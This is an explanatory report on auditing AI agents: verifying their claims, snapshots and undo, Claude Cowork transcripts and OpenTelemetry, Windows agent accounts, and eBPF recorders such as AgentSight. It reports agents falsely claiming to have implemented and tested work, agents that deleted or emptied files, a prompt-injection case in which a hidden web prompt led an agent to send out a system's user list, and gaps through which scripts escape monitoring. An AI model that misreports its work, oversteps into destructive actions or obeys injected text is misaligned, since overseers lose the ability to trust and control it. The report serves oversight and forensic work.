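In the three-file example, a listing straight after `mkdir` would show that there was no `project` folder, and the agent could stop before moving anything. If it checked only after the first `move`, it would find a file called `project` instead of a folder. That file would be a.txt, renamed but intact. A check after the third `move` would be too late to save two of the files.

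A quicker check is to look at the exit status, a number that every command returns when it finishes, with zero normally meaning success. This would catch an ordinary failure of `mkdir` but not the mistaken moves, because `move` is also meant to rename files and would return zero. An agent has to look at the disk to discover that a command worked but did the wrong thing.

The check also has to test what the user cares about. A directory listing can confirm that a file exists even if the file is empty or holds the wrong version. For a move, the harness could record the number, names and sizes of the files beforehand and check that they match at the destination. For an edit, it would have to open the file and compare the text.

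An agent's statement that it has checked its work is also a self-report. In *Antigravity bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes accepting the agent's proposed changes. The agent then reported that it had "successfully implemented and verified" the feature and that two sets of tests were passing. According to the user, the tool had written nothing to the disk and had not really run the tests. This is one unconfirmed complaint, but it shows why the harness or another program should do the check and save its output, so that a reader can see the folder listing itself and not only the agent's description of it.

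Another protection is to have a person approve each command. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude Code lets users decide which actions need their permission, but that some programmers let the agent make more decisions by itself, partly to save time. Approval works well against plainly dangerous commands, such as one that deletes a database. It would have helped Gupta less, because `move` was a sensible command if the folder existed, and a person could not tell from reading it that the folder was missing.

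Reading back can only check changes, so it cannot confirm an agent's statement that it never opened a file.

### What snapshots and backups can restore

A snapshot is a saved copy of a set of files at one moment. With a snapshot from just before the first `move`, Gupta could have restored his files without knowing whether they had overwritten each other or gone somewhere else.

Gemini CLI has a feature for this, called checkpointing. According to a copy of the Gemini CLI documentation, it saves the state of a project before AI-powered tools, such as `write_file`, modify any files. An organisation that relies on such a feature should test whether it also covers the agent's terminal commands. Gupta's agent moved the files with a terminal command, so a harness that takes snapshots only before its own editing tools run would not have taken one before the move. A project snapshot also can't restore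 files outside the project.

Many programmers use Git, a system that stores successive versions of a project, and several Hacker News commenters recommended saving a version before every request to an agent. Git normally keeps its history in a hidden folder inside the project, where an agent with the user's permissions can delete it along with the rest of the project. Some commenters therefore copied their work regularly to another machine, or ran the agent under a separate account that could change only certain files. One commenter pointed out that a sandbox limited to the project folder would not have saved Gupta's files, because they were in that folder.

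Undo features also need testing. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, another unconfirmed post on the same forum, a user reports that the tool's Undo did not restore the files. The user wanted the tool to read each file completely before opening it for writing. Opening a file in Python's ordinary writing mode empties it at once, so a script that does this before reading the file finds nothing to copy. A safer script writes the new version to a temporary file and replaces the original only when the new version is complete. The user also wanted the agent to stop automatically if many files suddenly shrank or became empty, which can be checked without understanding their contents.

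A snapshot does not include work done after it was taken, so restoring from a nightly copy can lose up to a day's work. Restoring files also does not undo a disclosure.

### When an agent's account is useful

Gupta's and Lemkin's cases show that false accounts happen, but not how often, because people rarely publish a write-up when an agent moves their files correctly and says so. To measure a rate, a researcher would have to sample ordinary tasks and compare every claim in the agent's closing messages with the disk or with a record that the agent did not write. A test full of broken tools and missing folders gives an agent far more opportunities to claim success falsely than routine office work does, so the test's failure rate would not apply to an ordinary office.

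The Hacker News commenters disagreed about whether it is worth asking an agent what went wrong. One argued that an agent has no insight into its own workings and will only imitate the answer a person might give. Another suggested testing this by giving a model an invented history of its actions and asking why it did them. In this commenter's experience, the model produces plausible reasons for things it never did.

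The commenter who had seen harnesses lose output defended the practice. He accepted that agents cannot examine their own reasoning but pointed out that they can reread the session, including parts that some products never show the user. An agent can search a long transcript much faster than a person, and an unexpected answer shows the user where to look. He had also seen Claude correctly report its own mistake after deleting a whole source file while trying to remove one unused function. Without prompting, it wrote, "Oops! I made a mistake," and ran a command that more or less restored the file.

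Both sides are partly right, because they have different questions in mind. An agent can find which commands it ran in its transcript, and a person can check its answer against the same text. To find out where the files are now, the agent has to look at the disk. It has no such source for why it chose a command, and the invented-history test gives good reason to distrust its explanation.

A purpose that the agent stated before acting is more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards, because it cannot have been adjusted to fit the outcome. In Gupta's session, the agent said it planned to create a folder and move the files there. Operating-system events might show a series of renames and the disappearance of some files, but not the plan, which an investigator needs to recognise the renames as a failed attempt to move the files.

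For routine work, a short closing message is also far easier to read than hundreds of file events, and most people will read nothing else. An organisation can make these messages easier to check by asking for specific details. A script can test "380 invoices moved to 42 supplier folders" in seconds, but it can't test "I sorted your invoices". It makes sense to check more carefully when a false claim would do more harm. If an agent says it has renamed some drafts, a look at the folder is enough. If it says it has copied the only set of client records and can now delete the originals, another program should open the copies and compare them with the originals before anything is deleted.

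## Claude Cowork and the session records employers can obtain

Gupta could publish his Gemini CLI session because he had the text on his own computer. An employer who wants to know months later what an agent did on an employee's laptop needs a copy stored elsewhere. At the start of 2026, Anthropic did not offer employers such a copy for Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. By autumn, companies on its Enterprise plan could retrieve transcripts of Cowork sessions, although a transcript is not a list of the files an agent opened.

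Cowork has the same underlying design as Claude Code. A user connects a folder and describes the result they want, such as an expense report made from photographs of receipts, and the agent reads, creates and edits files until it has finished. Anthropic launched Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Releasebot's *Claude Apps Release Notes* (2026) dates its general release on macOS and Windows to 9 April.

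### The months without a central record

Enterprise customers already had three sources of records about their staff's use of Claude. The audit log is a downloadable list of events from the past 180 days, such as sign-ins, new chats and file uploads, but it doesn't include the text of chats. A data export contains the chats themselves. The Compliance API, which Anthropic announced in August 2025 in *Claude Code and new admin controls for business plans*, lets a company's software fetch activity and content from Anthropic's servers.

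Cowork activity appeared in none of the three, as Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) warned administrators in March. Cowork kept its conversation history on each user's computer, where administrators could neither manage nor export it. Anthropic advised companies that needed audit trails not to "enable Cowork for regulated workloads".

The gap remained after the general release. On 17 May the legal technology digest eva reported, in *Anthropic's own docs say don't use Cowork for regulated workloads* (2026), that the warning was still in the documentation. Anthropic had just released 12 Cowork plug-ins for legal practice areas, and lawyers had become the product's largest group of users, outnumbering developers three to one.

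Adding Cowork to the audit log alone would have helped an investigator very little. The event types Anthropic lists for that log include a file upload to Claude but not an agent opening a file on the user's own disk.

### Syracuse University's decision

Syracuse University had a Claude Enterprise licence but kept Cowork switched off for everyone. The university's *Claude Cowork*, last updated in February 2026, gives six reasons. Its most critical concern was that it would have no central record of which files Cowork opened or what it did with them, and so could not properly investigate an incident. It also objected that the local history might stay on a laptop indefinitely or disappear when somebody reinstalled the machine.

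The other four reasons had less to do with records. A user might connect a folder of student records without realising how much access that gave the agent. Prompt injection could redirect the agent, and the university cited reports of Cowork deleting files by accident. Administrators could enable Cowork only for the whole organisation, not for selected staff. Finally, the product was still a preview. A complete log would have helped Syracuse investigate an exposed folder or a deleted file, but it would not have prevented either.

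Syracuse recommended Claude Code as an alternative, saying that "enterprise audit infrastructure" covered it. That coverage can't have included session transcripts from the Compliance API, because Anthropic added Claude Code and Cowork sessions to the API at the same time. An organisation that hears a product is "covered" should ask whether the record includes the agent's tool calls or only sign-ins and settings.

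The university later changed its mind and, in an email of 6 August, told faculty and staff that Cowork was available (Syracuse University, 2026). Students and employees can request it after watching a training video, according to *Claude Code and Claude Cowork Now Available*. The notice does not mention audit coverage as a reason for the change. By then Anthropic had also ended the preview and introduced role-based access, which removed at least two of the other objections.

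### OpenTelemetry as a stopgap

While the central records were missing, Anthropic pointed companies to OpenTelemetry, an open format for streaming event records from software as it runs. Customers on the Team and Enterprise plans could use it. Cowork exported nothing until an administrator entered the address of a collector, a server that receives the events. The customer had to run the collector, store the data and decide who would read it.

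Anthropic's *Monitoring*, in a version from June, lists five kinds of event:

- a prompt from the user
- a decision to accept or reject a tool call, and whether the user or a setting made it
- the result of a tool call, with the tool's name, its running time, the size of its output and whether it succeeded
- a request to the model, with an estimated cost
- a failed request to the model

Anthropic later added an event for the model's reply. Every event includes the user's email address and the paths of the folders connected to the session. A shared identifier links each event to the prompt that triggered it, so an investigator can reconstruct the steps that followed a request.

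Anthropic said in March that this stream "doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes", and *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* repeated the point in November. Neither version gives a reason, but the design suggests several. By default the events contain no prompts or tool inputs, so an investigator might see that a file-reading tool ran successfully and returned 24,000 bytes, but not which file it read. To get file paths, the company has to install a setting on each employee's computer through its device management software.

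Even with that setting, the June version cut any string in a tool's input at 512 characters and the whole input at about 4,000. A file path would normally fit, but a long script would lose most of its text. Cowork also sent events from its own virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the laptop, and the machine silently dropped them if the company's network rules did not allow the collector's address. Anthropic explains in a later version that Cowork now adds the address to the permitted list itself.

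The stream holds some information that the newer transcripts lack, such as whether a person approved a tool call. It also reaches the company while the agent is still working, so a security team can respond before the session ends.

### What a session record contains

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced the missing coverage in the summer of 2026. The announcement is undated, but it probably came after eva's report of 17 May, and it came no later than August, when Anthropic's guide to outside security tools described the coverage as "in beta". The beta has since ended for both products. In October, Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* described their session endpoints, the addresses from which software fetches the records, as stable.

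The announcement promised the content of tool calls, with "web and MCP" in brackets. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Read literally, the phrase covers a web search or a query to a connected mail system, but not a file on the laptop.

Records of Cowork sessions on a user's machine include local file reads when the agent uses its file-reading tool. In Anthropic's technical documentation, *Retrieve session transcripts* gives a sample record in which the agent calls a tool named "Read" with a file's path, and the next message contains the text that the tool returned. The sample has no shell command, but Anthropic's general description covers tool calls and their results without excluding any local tool, so the text of a command and whatever it prints should appear as well.

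| Part of the session | What the record holds for a session on a user's computer |
|---|---|
| Conversation | The text of the user's prompts and the agent's replies |
| Tool calls | The tool's name, its input, the text it returned and whether it reported an error |
| Skills and artifacts | Instructions loaded for a task and documents the agent generated, where they passed through the conversation as text |
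| Identity | The user's verified ID and email address, the organisation and the product |
| Identifiers and times | An ID for the session and for each message, with times in UTC |
| Placeholders only | Images, PDFs and other content that is not text; the product's standing instructions to the model |
| Missing | The model's reasoning before it replies, the definitions of its tools, and details of the computer such as workspace paths |

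The harness has to send tool results to Claude, as it would to any remote model, and Anthropic's servers store the exchange as it arrives. Anthropic can therefore supply the session record without installing anything on the laptop. The company warns that the transcript records the exchange with Claude, "not what occurred on the device".

Sessions are captured only while the employee is signed in with the employer's Enterprise account, so the employer has no session records to retrieve if an employee uses a personal Claude account on a work laptop. Syracuse University's *Claude, for everyone at Syracuse* tells people to sign in with their university address every time.

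The records omit some sessions even when employees follow the rules. The launch announcement excluded Claude Code on the web, Claude Code through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. The current documentation keeps those exclusions and also excludes local sessions under "zero data retention", an arrangement for customers who do not want Anthropic to keep their content. Cowork sessions that run on Anthropic's servers are included, but a reviewer must request them from a separate endpoint.

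Anthropic keeps transcripts of local sessions for six years by default. A company can set a shorter or longer period, but organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, get at most 30 days. Each exchange with the model expires separately, so a session that lasted several weeks loses its beginning first. Cloud sessions have no default limit, but if a user deletes one, the employer can no longer retrieve it. The server copy of a local session stays until the retention period ends, so it is harder for an employee to remove than the history on the laptop.

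### Did the agent open the payroll file on 3 June?

Suppose a company learns that an outsider has seen staff salaries. An employee in New York was using Cowork on 3 June, and an investigator wants to know whether the agent opened the payroll file that day.

There may be no transcript for 3 June 2026, because coverage may not have existed by then and Anthropic cannot recreate sessions that ended before capture began for a company. The same applies in any later year if the company had not yet enabled the Compliance API or had switched it off. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, advises them to turn recording on before staff get access, because nobody can fill the gap later. Without a transcript, the investigator would depend on the history on the employee's computer and any events the company had collected.

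Even with capture on, the investigator has to find the right sessions. Searching for sessions created on 3 June would miss one that began on 2 June and continued the next day, so the search should also cover the time of last activity. Times are in UTC, so anything the employee did after 8 p.m. in New York on 3 June is dated 4 June. The investigator also needs to search cloud sessions separately, because they can open files on the laptop through the Claude Desktop app if the user has connected the folder. That search should not filter by the employee's name, because Anthropic's records assign a scheduled cloud task to an agent rather than to the person who set it up, and the filter would leave it out.

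The transcript contains different information about a file depending on how the agent accessed it. The table compares the transcript with a file-access log, in which the operating system records each time a file is opened. The comparison assumes the company has set up such a log.

| What happened on 3 June | Session transcript | File-access log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read payroll.csv with its file-reading tool | The path and the text it returned | The opening, with the time, program and account |
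| The agent read payroll.pdf | The call with the path, and a placeholder for any PDF content | The opening |
| The agent listed the folder but opened nothing | The file's name in the listing | No opening of the file |
| A script written in the session opened the file | The script's text and whatever it printed | The opening, by the script's process |
| A script already on the disk opened the file | The command that started it and whatever it printed | The opening, by the script's process |
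| The employee opened the file in Excel | Nothing | The opening, by Excel |

In the first case, the investigator can say with some confidence that the agent read the payroll file. The call contains the path, and the investigator can compare the returned text with the file. In Anthropic's sample, the call and the result are 27 seconds apart, so the transcript would show that the reading happened within that interval, but not exactly when. A call with no result is weaker evidence. The result reaches Anthropic only with the harness's next request to the model, so if the user closed the app before that request, the tool might have read the file even though the transcript contains none of its text.

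The path can also be ambiguous. In the sample record it is relative to the working folder, and the transcript leaves out workspace paths. If a company has a real payroll file and a training copy with invented salaries, both named "payroll.csv", the transcript may not show which one the agent read. The OpenTelemetry events include the full paths of connected folders and share user and organisation identifiers with the transcripts, so an investigator can match the two by person and time.

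It is harder to tell whether the agent saw a particular person's salary, because the Compliance API returns only the first 10,000 bytes of a tool result unless the reviewer asks for more. In a payroll file with 400 rows of 60 bytes each, that covers about 166 employees. The record marks the text as truncated, and the reviewer can request up to about 1.05 million bytes, enough for the whole file. A reviewer who overlooked the mark could wrongly conclude that the agent never received the salary in row 300.

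Nobody could answer this question from a file-access log. The transcript can also show why Claude opened the file. If the employee typed "check last month's overtime against payroll", opening the file was part of the task. But the employer, or anyone else who obtains the record, can also read the salaries in the transcript, because Anthropic does not mask personal data or passwords in it.

### What a script can do unseen

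Payroll files are often Excel workbooks, which are not plain text, so the agent may well use a script to read one. Suppose it runs a script called `total_pay.py` that was already in the folder. The script opens the workbook, adds up a column and prints "Total: 1,284,000". The transcript would contain the command and that line, but not the workbook's name or any individual salary.

If the agent had written the script during the session, the investigator could at least read its code, as in the invoice example. In either case, the salaries might never have reached Anthropic, which a data protection officer would also want to know.

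Besides reading the workbook, a script could copy it to another connected folder under an ordinary name and print only "done", or send the data to a server if the company's network rules for Cowork allowed the address. If the script was already on the disk, the transcript would look the same in each case. Turning on full OpenTelemetry content would not solve this, because the file paths in those events come from the inputs to the agent's tools, not from monitoring the disk.

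Where the script runs affects how well other software on the laptop can monitor it. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that Cowork reads and writes files in connected folders directly on the user's computer, but runs shell commands and code in a separate Linux virtual machine. Security software that monitors programs on the laptop may have limited visibility into programs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators run their own security sensor there for local sessions, in beta on macOS and Windows.

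### When the transcript shows nothing

Even if the investigator finds no mention of the payroll file, Claude may have opened it through a script, or the session may have used a route that Anthropic doesn't capture. When Anthropic marks a message as "not captured", the content may be missing or the company may be withholding it under its own data policies. A search for a known session can also return "not found" for four reasons, including expiry and zero data retention, and the response doesn't show which one applies.

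Many companies regularly copy transcripts into their own security systems, but this archive may have gaps too. Anthropic warns that if each copy picks up from the exact time the last one began, the archive can permanently miss a session whose final exchange was still being indexed. The session would remain on Anthropic's servers until it expired, so an investigator who finds nothing in the archive should also check there.

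The list of connected folders may be better evidence that the agent did not open the payroll file. Cowork's permission system is meant to restrict the agent to folders that the user has connected, and OpenTelemetry events include those folders' paths even when the company has turned content off. If the payroll file was in a Finance folder and no session that day had that folder or a parent folder connected, the agent probably could not have opened it, with or without a script. This assumes that the permission system worked and that all the events reached the collector. The investigator would also need to check for other copies of the payroll data, such as one the agent could reach through a connector to the company's cloud storage. Calls to connectors appear in the transcript.

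Some security vendors try to combine the records automatically. IBM is testing a feature of its Guardium product, available only in private preview, that matches Claude activity from the Compliance API with logs from tools and databases, using details such as the user, time and session. According to IBM, the database records show which tables or columns an agent "actually touched". IBM sells this product, but its reason for combining the logs fits the payroll case. If the salaries were in a monitored database, its log could show the query. If they were in a workbook on a laptop, the company would need the laptop's own record of file openings.

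Even that record might not show who was responsible. If it showed that Excel had opened the workbook, the employee was probably responsible, but if it showed Python, either the agent or the employee could have run the script.

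## Windows agent accounts and telling the agent from the user

By default, an agent works under the employee's login, so in the payroll case the account name in a file-access log would not show whether the employee or the agent had started Python. The log would list the employee's account even if the agent opened the file while she was at lunch.

Windows can give an AI agent its own account, separate from the user's. Microsoft began testing this in 2025 and released part of it a year later. The separate account makes it much easier to tell whether the agent or the user did something, but only on the computers and for the agents that use it.

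### How many organisations have this problem

According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly tell AI agents' activity from people's. The alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. The software company Aembit, which sells identity management for agents and so benefits from a high figure, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

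Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes the 68% as organisations that cannot "very clearly" distinguish the two. If the questionnaire used those words, the figure may include organisations that can usually tell them apart but would not claim to do so very clearly. The survey also covered agents of every kind, many of them on servers, so it does not measure how often the problem arises on employees' laptops.

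The answers about logins depend less on how respondents interpret "clearly". In the survey, 52% of organisations gave agents workload identities, which belong to software rather than a person. Shared service accounts were used by 43%, and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity. Some organisations did more than one of these. A log can show that software opened a file through a shared service account, but not which software. If an agent works under a human user's identity, the log cannot show whether the person or software opened the file.

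An agent that uses an employee's login is also harder to stop. The most common emergency measure in the survey, which 49% of organisations used, was to disable the agent's identity or revoke its access tokens. When the login is shared, this also locks the employee out.

### An account for each agent

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced the design in October, together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in a person's apps. The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the person keeps working in their own. Each agent has its own standard account, without administrator rights, and the programs it starts run under that account. If an agent in a workspace started the Python script in the payroll case, a file-access log would show the agent's account and not the employee's.

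Every file and folder in Windows has an access control list, which specifies what each account may do with it. Windows checks this list when a program tries to open the file. These lists also keep two people who share a computer out of each other's documents. macOS grants Full Disk Access to an app rather than to an account, and the app still runs under the user's account.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains how an agent's account gets access to files:

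1. An administrator turns on a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. It then applies to everyone who uses the computer, and Windows can create agent accounts.
2. A new agent account can use the apps installed for all users and open any folder that every signed-in account can open, such as the public folders. It has only limited access to the user's profile, where personal files normally are.
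3. When an agent needs personal files, it can request six folders in the profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Windows asks the user for consent.
4. Each agent has a settings page where the user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow". One agent's permission does not carry over to another.
5. To close the six folders to all agents at once, an administrator turns off the setting from the first step.

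In the first test version, agents could read and write in the six folders without a consent prompt once the setting was on. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) reported that Microsoft changed its documentation on 5 December to say that agents must ask for consent.

Each of the three options applies to all six folders at once, so a user who wants an agent to tidy Downloads must also give it access to Documents, where the payroll workbook may be. Windows also grants read and write access together. To give narrower access, the user can share a single folder with the agent's account, as they would with a colleague's.

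By default, Windows usually lets every signed-in account open a new folder created directly on the C: drive. An agent may therefore be able to read a company's files in `C:\Payroll` without asking anyone for permission.

Consent is broader still for connectors, small programs through which an agent uses other apps. According to Microsoft's documentation on containing them, a connector runs under a separate agent account and needs the user's consent to read personal files. But that consent covers the app that uses the connector, so every other connector in the app gets the same access. If a user agrees because a calendar connector needs the Documents folder, a connector for a web service in the same app could read that folder too. A contained connector can also use the internet, so the separate account alone does not stop it from sending out files it is allowed to read.

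### What Microsoft has promised and what it has released

Microsoft's stated goal is for all of an agent's actions to be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". Under its 2025 principles, agents must be able to produce logs of their activities, and Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log". Such a log would let a reader detect later changes, like the hash-chained and signed records that Nian and colleagues describe. Microsoft states this only as a principle, and the same support page explains how to manage an agent's file access but not how to open or check such a log.

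Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) made the more modest promise that administrators would be able to observe agent accounts with the event-log tools they already use. This is useful because a security team can search for an agent's account as easily as for a person's. But Windows does not normally log each file opening unless an administrator has turned on auditing for those files, so a separate account identifies the agent only in the events that are logged.

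In June 2026 Microsoft presented a second, more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Developers list the files and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement of the general release, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's files and read the production server's configuration, but it cannot modify that configuration, even if the model selects that as the quickest way to finish. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* dates the announcement to 7 October.

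MXC offers several kinds of container, which differ in whether the agent gets its own account. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that a session container has a distinct account, and Windows attributes all activity in the container to that account. A process container is lighter and faster, and runs inside the user's own environment. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent uses process containers. A process container limits which files the agent can open, but the log normally still shows the employee's account.

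A practical reason for this choice is that a program in a separate session has no direct access to the user's credentials, settings and open windows, and a programmer's agent often needs some of them. For such agents, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes another method, in which the agent stays in the user's session and Windows can tag its processes so that a log can separate them from the user's. The page adds that Entra, Microsoft's identity service, "will help" distinguish the agent's actions from the person's.

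| Part of the system | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agent workspaces and the file settings for each agent | Experimental |
| Tamper-evident log of agents' activities | A principle stated in 2025 |
| Process containers, in the user's session | Released |
| Session containers, with a separate account | Released |
| Entra separating agent activity from user activity | Announced for later |
| Central rules and monitoring through Intune and Agent 365, Microsoft's management tools | Announced for later |

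Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) also notes that Microsoft left the identity controls for later. So in October a company could already limit what many agents accessed on Windows, but it still lacked the promised way to tell an agent in the user's session from the user.

MXC produces its own reports, but only for process containers on Windows. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes a "learning" mode, which blocks forbidden operations and lists them, and a "permissive" mode, which allows them and lists them. Both help a developer find out which permissions an agent needs. They are much less useful to the payroll investigator because they record only attempts to do what the rules forbid. If the rules allowed the agent to use the Finance folder, neither report would show that it opened the payroll workbook.

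### What Purview records when Copilot uses a file

Microsoft already names both the user and the agent in its records for a different product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel, Teams and the company's other office programs. These records go into the audit log of Microsoft Purview, a set of compliance tools. According to Microsoft, a company that has auditing turned on needs no further setup, and the log keeps entries for 180 days by default.

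Suppose the payroll workbook is on SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared company files, and an employee asks Copilot about last month's overtime. The audit entry records who she is, the time, the app she was using and the files Copilot accessed to produce its answer. Microsoft's sample entry includes a document's full SharePoint address and file type. If she used a special-purpose agent, such as one her company built in Copilot Studio, the entry can also include that agent's identifier and name.

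Purview attributes file access better than a separate agent account alone. An ordinary file-access log has one account field, which can name either the employee or the agent. Purview has a field for each, so a reader can see that the agent used the file on the employee's behalf.

The entry leaves out what the employee asked, though Microsoft says it includes identifiers for the conversation and its messages. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the audit log contains only the conversation's identifier, not its text. A separate Microsoft tool "attempts to retrieve" the text. If that fails, an investigator knows that Copilot used the payroll workbook to answer the employee, but not whether the employee asked for a colleague's salary or Copilot found the workbook while searching for something else. The entry also does not show which rows of the workbook Copilot used.

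In 2025 a security researcher showed that Copilot had accessed some files without an entry in the audit log, and Microsoft fixed the fault. Copilot may therefore have accessed a file before the fix even if the log has no entry for it. This no longer matters for most companies, because entries that old have expired unless the company chose to keep them longer.

These records also cover only Copilot and related agents. If Claude Code opens a payroll file on a laptop's disk, Purview's Copilot log will have no entry for it.

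### What a separate account can settle

If a file-access log shows that an agent's account opened the payroll workbook, a program in the agent's session almost certainly opened it. An entry under the employee's account is less conclusive, because she may have opened the workbook herself or an agent outside the workspace may have opened it under her login.

Such agents are common. According to Clubic, MXC protects an agent on Windows 11 only if the developer has built it into the product. Codex and GitHub Copilot supported it in October, and Claude Code was due to follow. JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026) also lists Meta's Muse among the agents that Microsoft expected to support it soon. Employees can also install agents that the IT department doesn't know about. In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% of enterprises had unknown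 AI agents in their environments.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security software will recognise 60 types of local agent, including Claude Code and Codex, and that Microsoft is extending its agent identities to previously unknown agents that its sensors discover. A company without such a tool needs another way to rule out an agent on an employee's computer before it can take the employee's name in a log to mean that the employee acted.

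A person may also act inside the agent's session, because Microsoft lets the user watch Copilot Actions at work and take over at any point. If the user's clicks then run under the agent's account, the log would attribute them to the agent. Microsoft does not say in its description of the feature whether Windows records when the user takes over. Actions that the agent set up may also be logged under the user's account. For example, an agent might save a script in Documents, and the employee might run it the next morning. Windows would correctly record that her account ran the script, although she may not have known what was in it.

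Windows can give an agent either a local identity or one from Entra. A local identity exists only on the employee's computer, so the company's file servers will not recognise it. If the agent signs in to a server with her credentials instead, the server's log will again show only her name. An organisation that keeps confidential files on servers should therefore check which identity the agent uses there, as well as on the laptop.

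Even a perfect record of what the agent's account did doesn't show which task each action was for. Suppose the employee asks an agent at 2 p.m. to sort invoices and at 2.05 p.m. to prepare an overtime report, and both tasks run until 2.30. At 2.10 the agent's account opens the payroll workbook. This is reasonable for the report but not for the invoices, and the time alone doesn't show which task led to it. To find out, the investigator needs the transcript or permissions granted separately for each task.

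Microsoft announced permissions of that kind in October under the name Dynamic Permissions. According to Help Net Security, an agent would receive only the authority it needs for an approved task, and that authority could shrink or expire as the task changes or ends. OpenAI likewise recommends credentials for a single task. If the invoice task never had permission to open the payroll workbook, the investigator could rule that task out without reading the transcript. This works only if somebody defines the tasks narrowly, because a permission for "office work" would cover both invoices and payroll.

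An agent account also can't show whether the agent did what the user meant. The log entry would look the same if the employee asked for the payroll figures, if the agent misunderstood a request for the overtime rules, or if a prompt injection in an invoice made it look for salaries. In all three cases, the agent used a permission it had. An employee who wanted to copy the salaries could ask the agent to do it, and the file-access log would show the agent's account instead of hers. The best evidence for distinguishing these cases is her prompt, which is in the transcript.

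This matters most when an employer is considering disciplinary action. If agents run under an employee's login, a log entry with her name is not enough to show that she opened a file. Even if the agents have their own accounts, the employer can't clear her just because the entry has an agent's name.

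## Recording agents from the operating system

If an agent runs under a separate Windows account and the computer records file openings, the log can show that the agent's program opened the payroll workbook, but not which of the agent's tasks the program was working on. Several research groups have built recorders that collect events from the operating system while an agent works and try to connect each event to the request that led to it.

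### What happens below a tool call

Suppose an employee asks an agent to run the monthly figures. The harness logs one tool call, `bash monthly.sh`, and its output, "done". The script starts Python, which gets the payroll workbook's location from a settings file and opens the workbook. Python then starts a compression program, which saves a copy of the workbook in another folder. As in the invoice example, the transcript names neither the workbook nor the copy, because the programs that the script starts don't send the harness a record of the files they use.

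Even the entries in a transcript are uncertain evidence of what happened on the machine. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a logged command does not prove that the program ran. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends the same payment instruction twice. From the transcript alone, an operator cannot tell whether the payment tool ran twice or ran once and left two entries. When other programs do the work, the order of transcript entries is also weak evidence of what caused what.

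The security company Sysdig says that about seven processes (running programs) carry out every action an agent writes in its log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. Sysdig gave the figure when it launched a product that monitors those processes, and the article gives no sample size or method. The figure also doesn't show how many files an agent opened, because a single process can open thousands.

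### How an eBPF recorder works

Most of the research recorders use eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. A recorder with sufficient privileges attaches a program to a type of event, such as the opening of a file, and the kernel runs the program every time that event occurs. The kernel loads a program only if its verifier can establish, among other things, that the program will finish and will access only valid memory. These checks make it reasonably safe to run monitoring code inside the kernel of a working computer.

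The recorder works without support from the harness because every program has to access files through the kernel, but the kernel must be trustworthy. *Agent-Warden* states this assumption. Its design covers an agent that misbehaves with ordinary rights, but not one that has gained control of the kernel.

A computer produces file events constantly, and most have nothing to do with the agent. A recorder uses process ancestry to find the ones that do. On Linux, a program usually starts another by calling `fork`, which copies the running process, and then `execve`, which replaces the copy's contents with the new program. The recorder starts its list with the harness's process number and adds every child.

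In the monthly figures example, suppose the harness is process 100. It starts the shell as process 101, the shell starts Python as 102, and Python starts the compression program as 103. When process 103 saves the copy, the recorder finds 103 on its list and keeps the event. If the employee opens the same workbook in Excel, Excel's process is not on the list, so the recorder discards the event inside the kernel. The recorder must also remove processes from the list when they end, because Linux reuses their numbers.

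In the payroll case, if Python opened the workbook under the employee's account, the recorded ancestry would therefore have shown whether that process came from the agent or from a window where she had typed the command herself.

### Matching system events to the model's replies

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds the agent's conversation with the model to this record. A network monitor cannot read that conversation because the harness encrypts it before sending it. AgentSight instead attaches to functions in the harness's encryption library and copies each prompt just before encryption and each reply just after decryption.

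To link a system event to a reply, the software then checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and whether the reply contained the same file name, web address or command. A second language model reads the combined trace and writes an assessment.

In their security test, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page, where a hidden prompt made it read the computer's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence, from the web page visit through the transmission, in 521 events that it merged into 37. The second model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal and gave the trace a high attack score.

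In two other case studies, a research agent repeated a failing web search, and a team of six coding agents delayed one another by locking files. These cases show that the method can reconstruct a sequence of events that the researchers already understand. Zheng and colleagues do not report what share of all relevant events AgentSight captured or how often it linked an event to the wrong reply.

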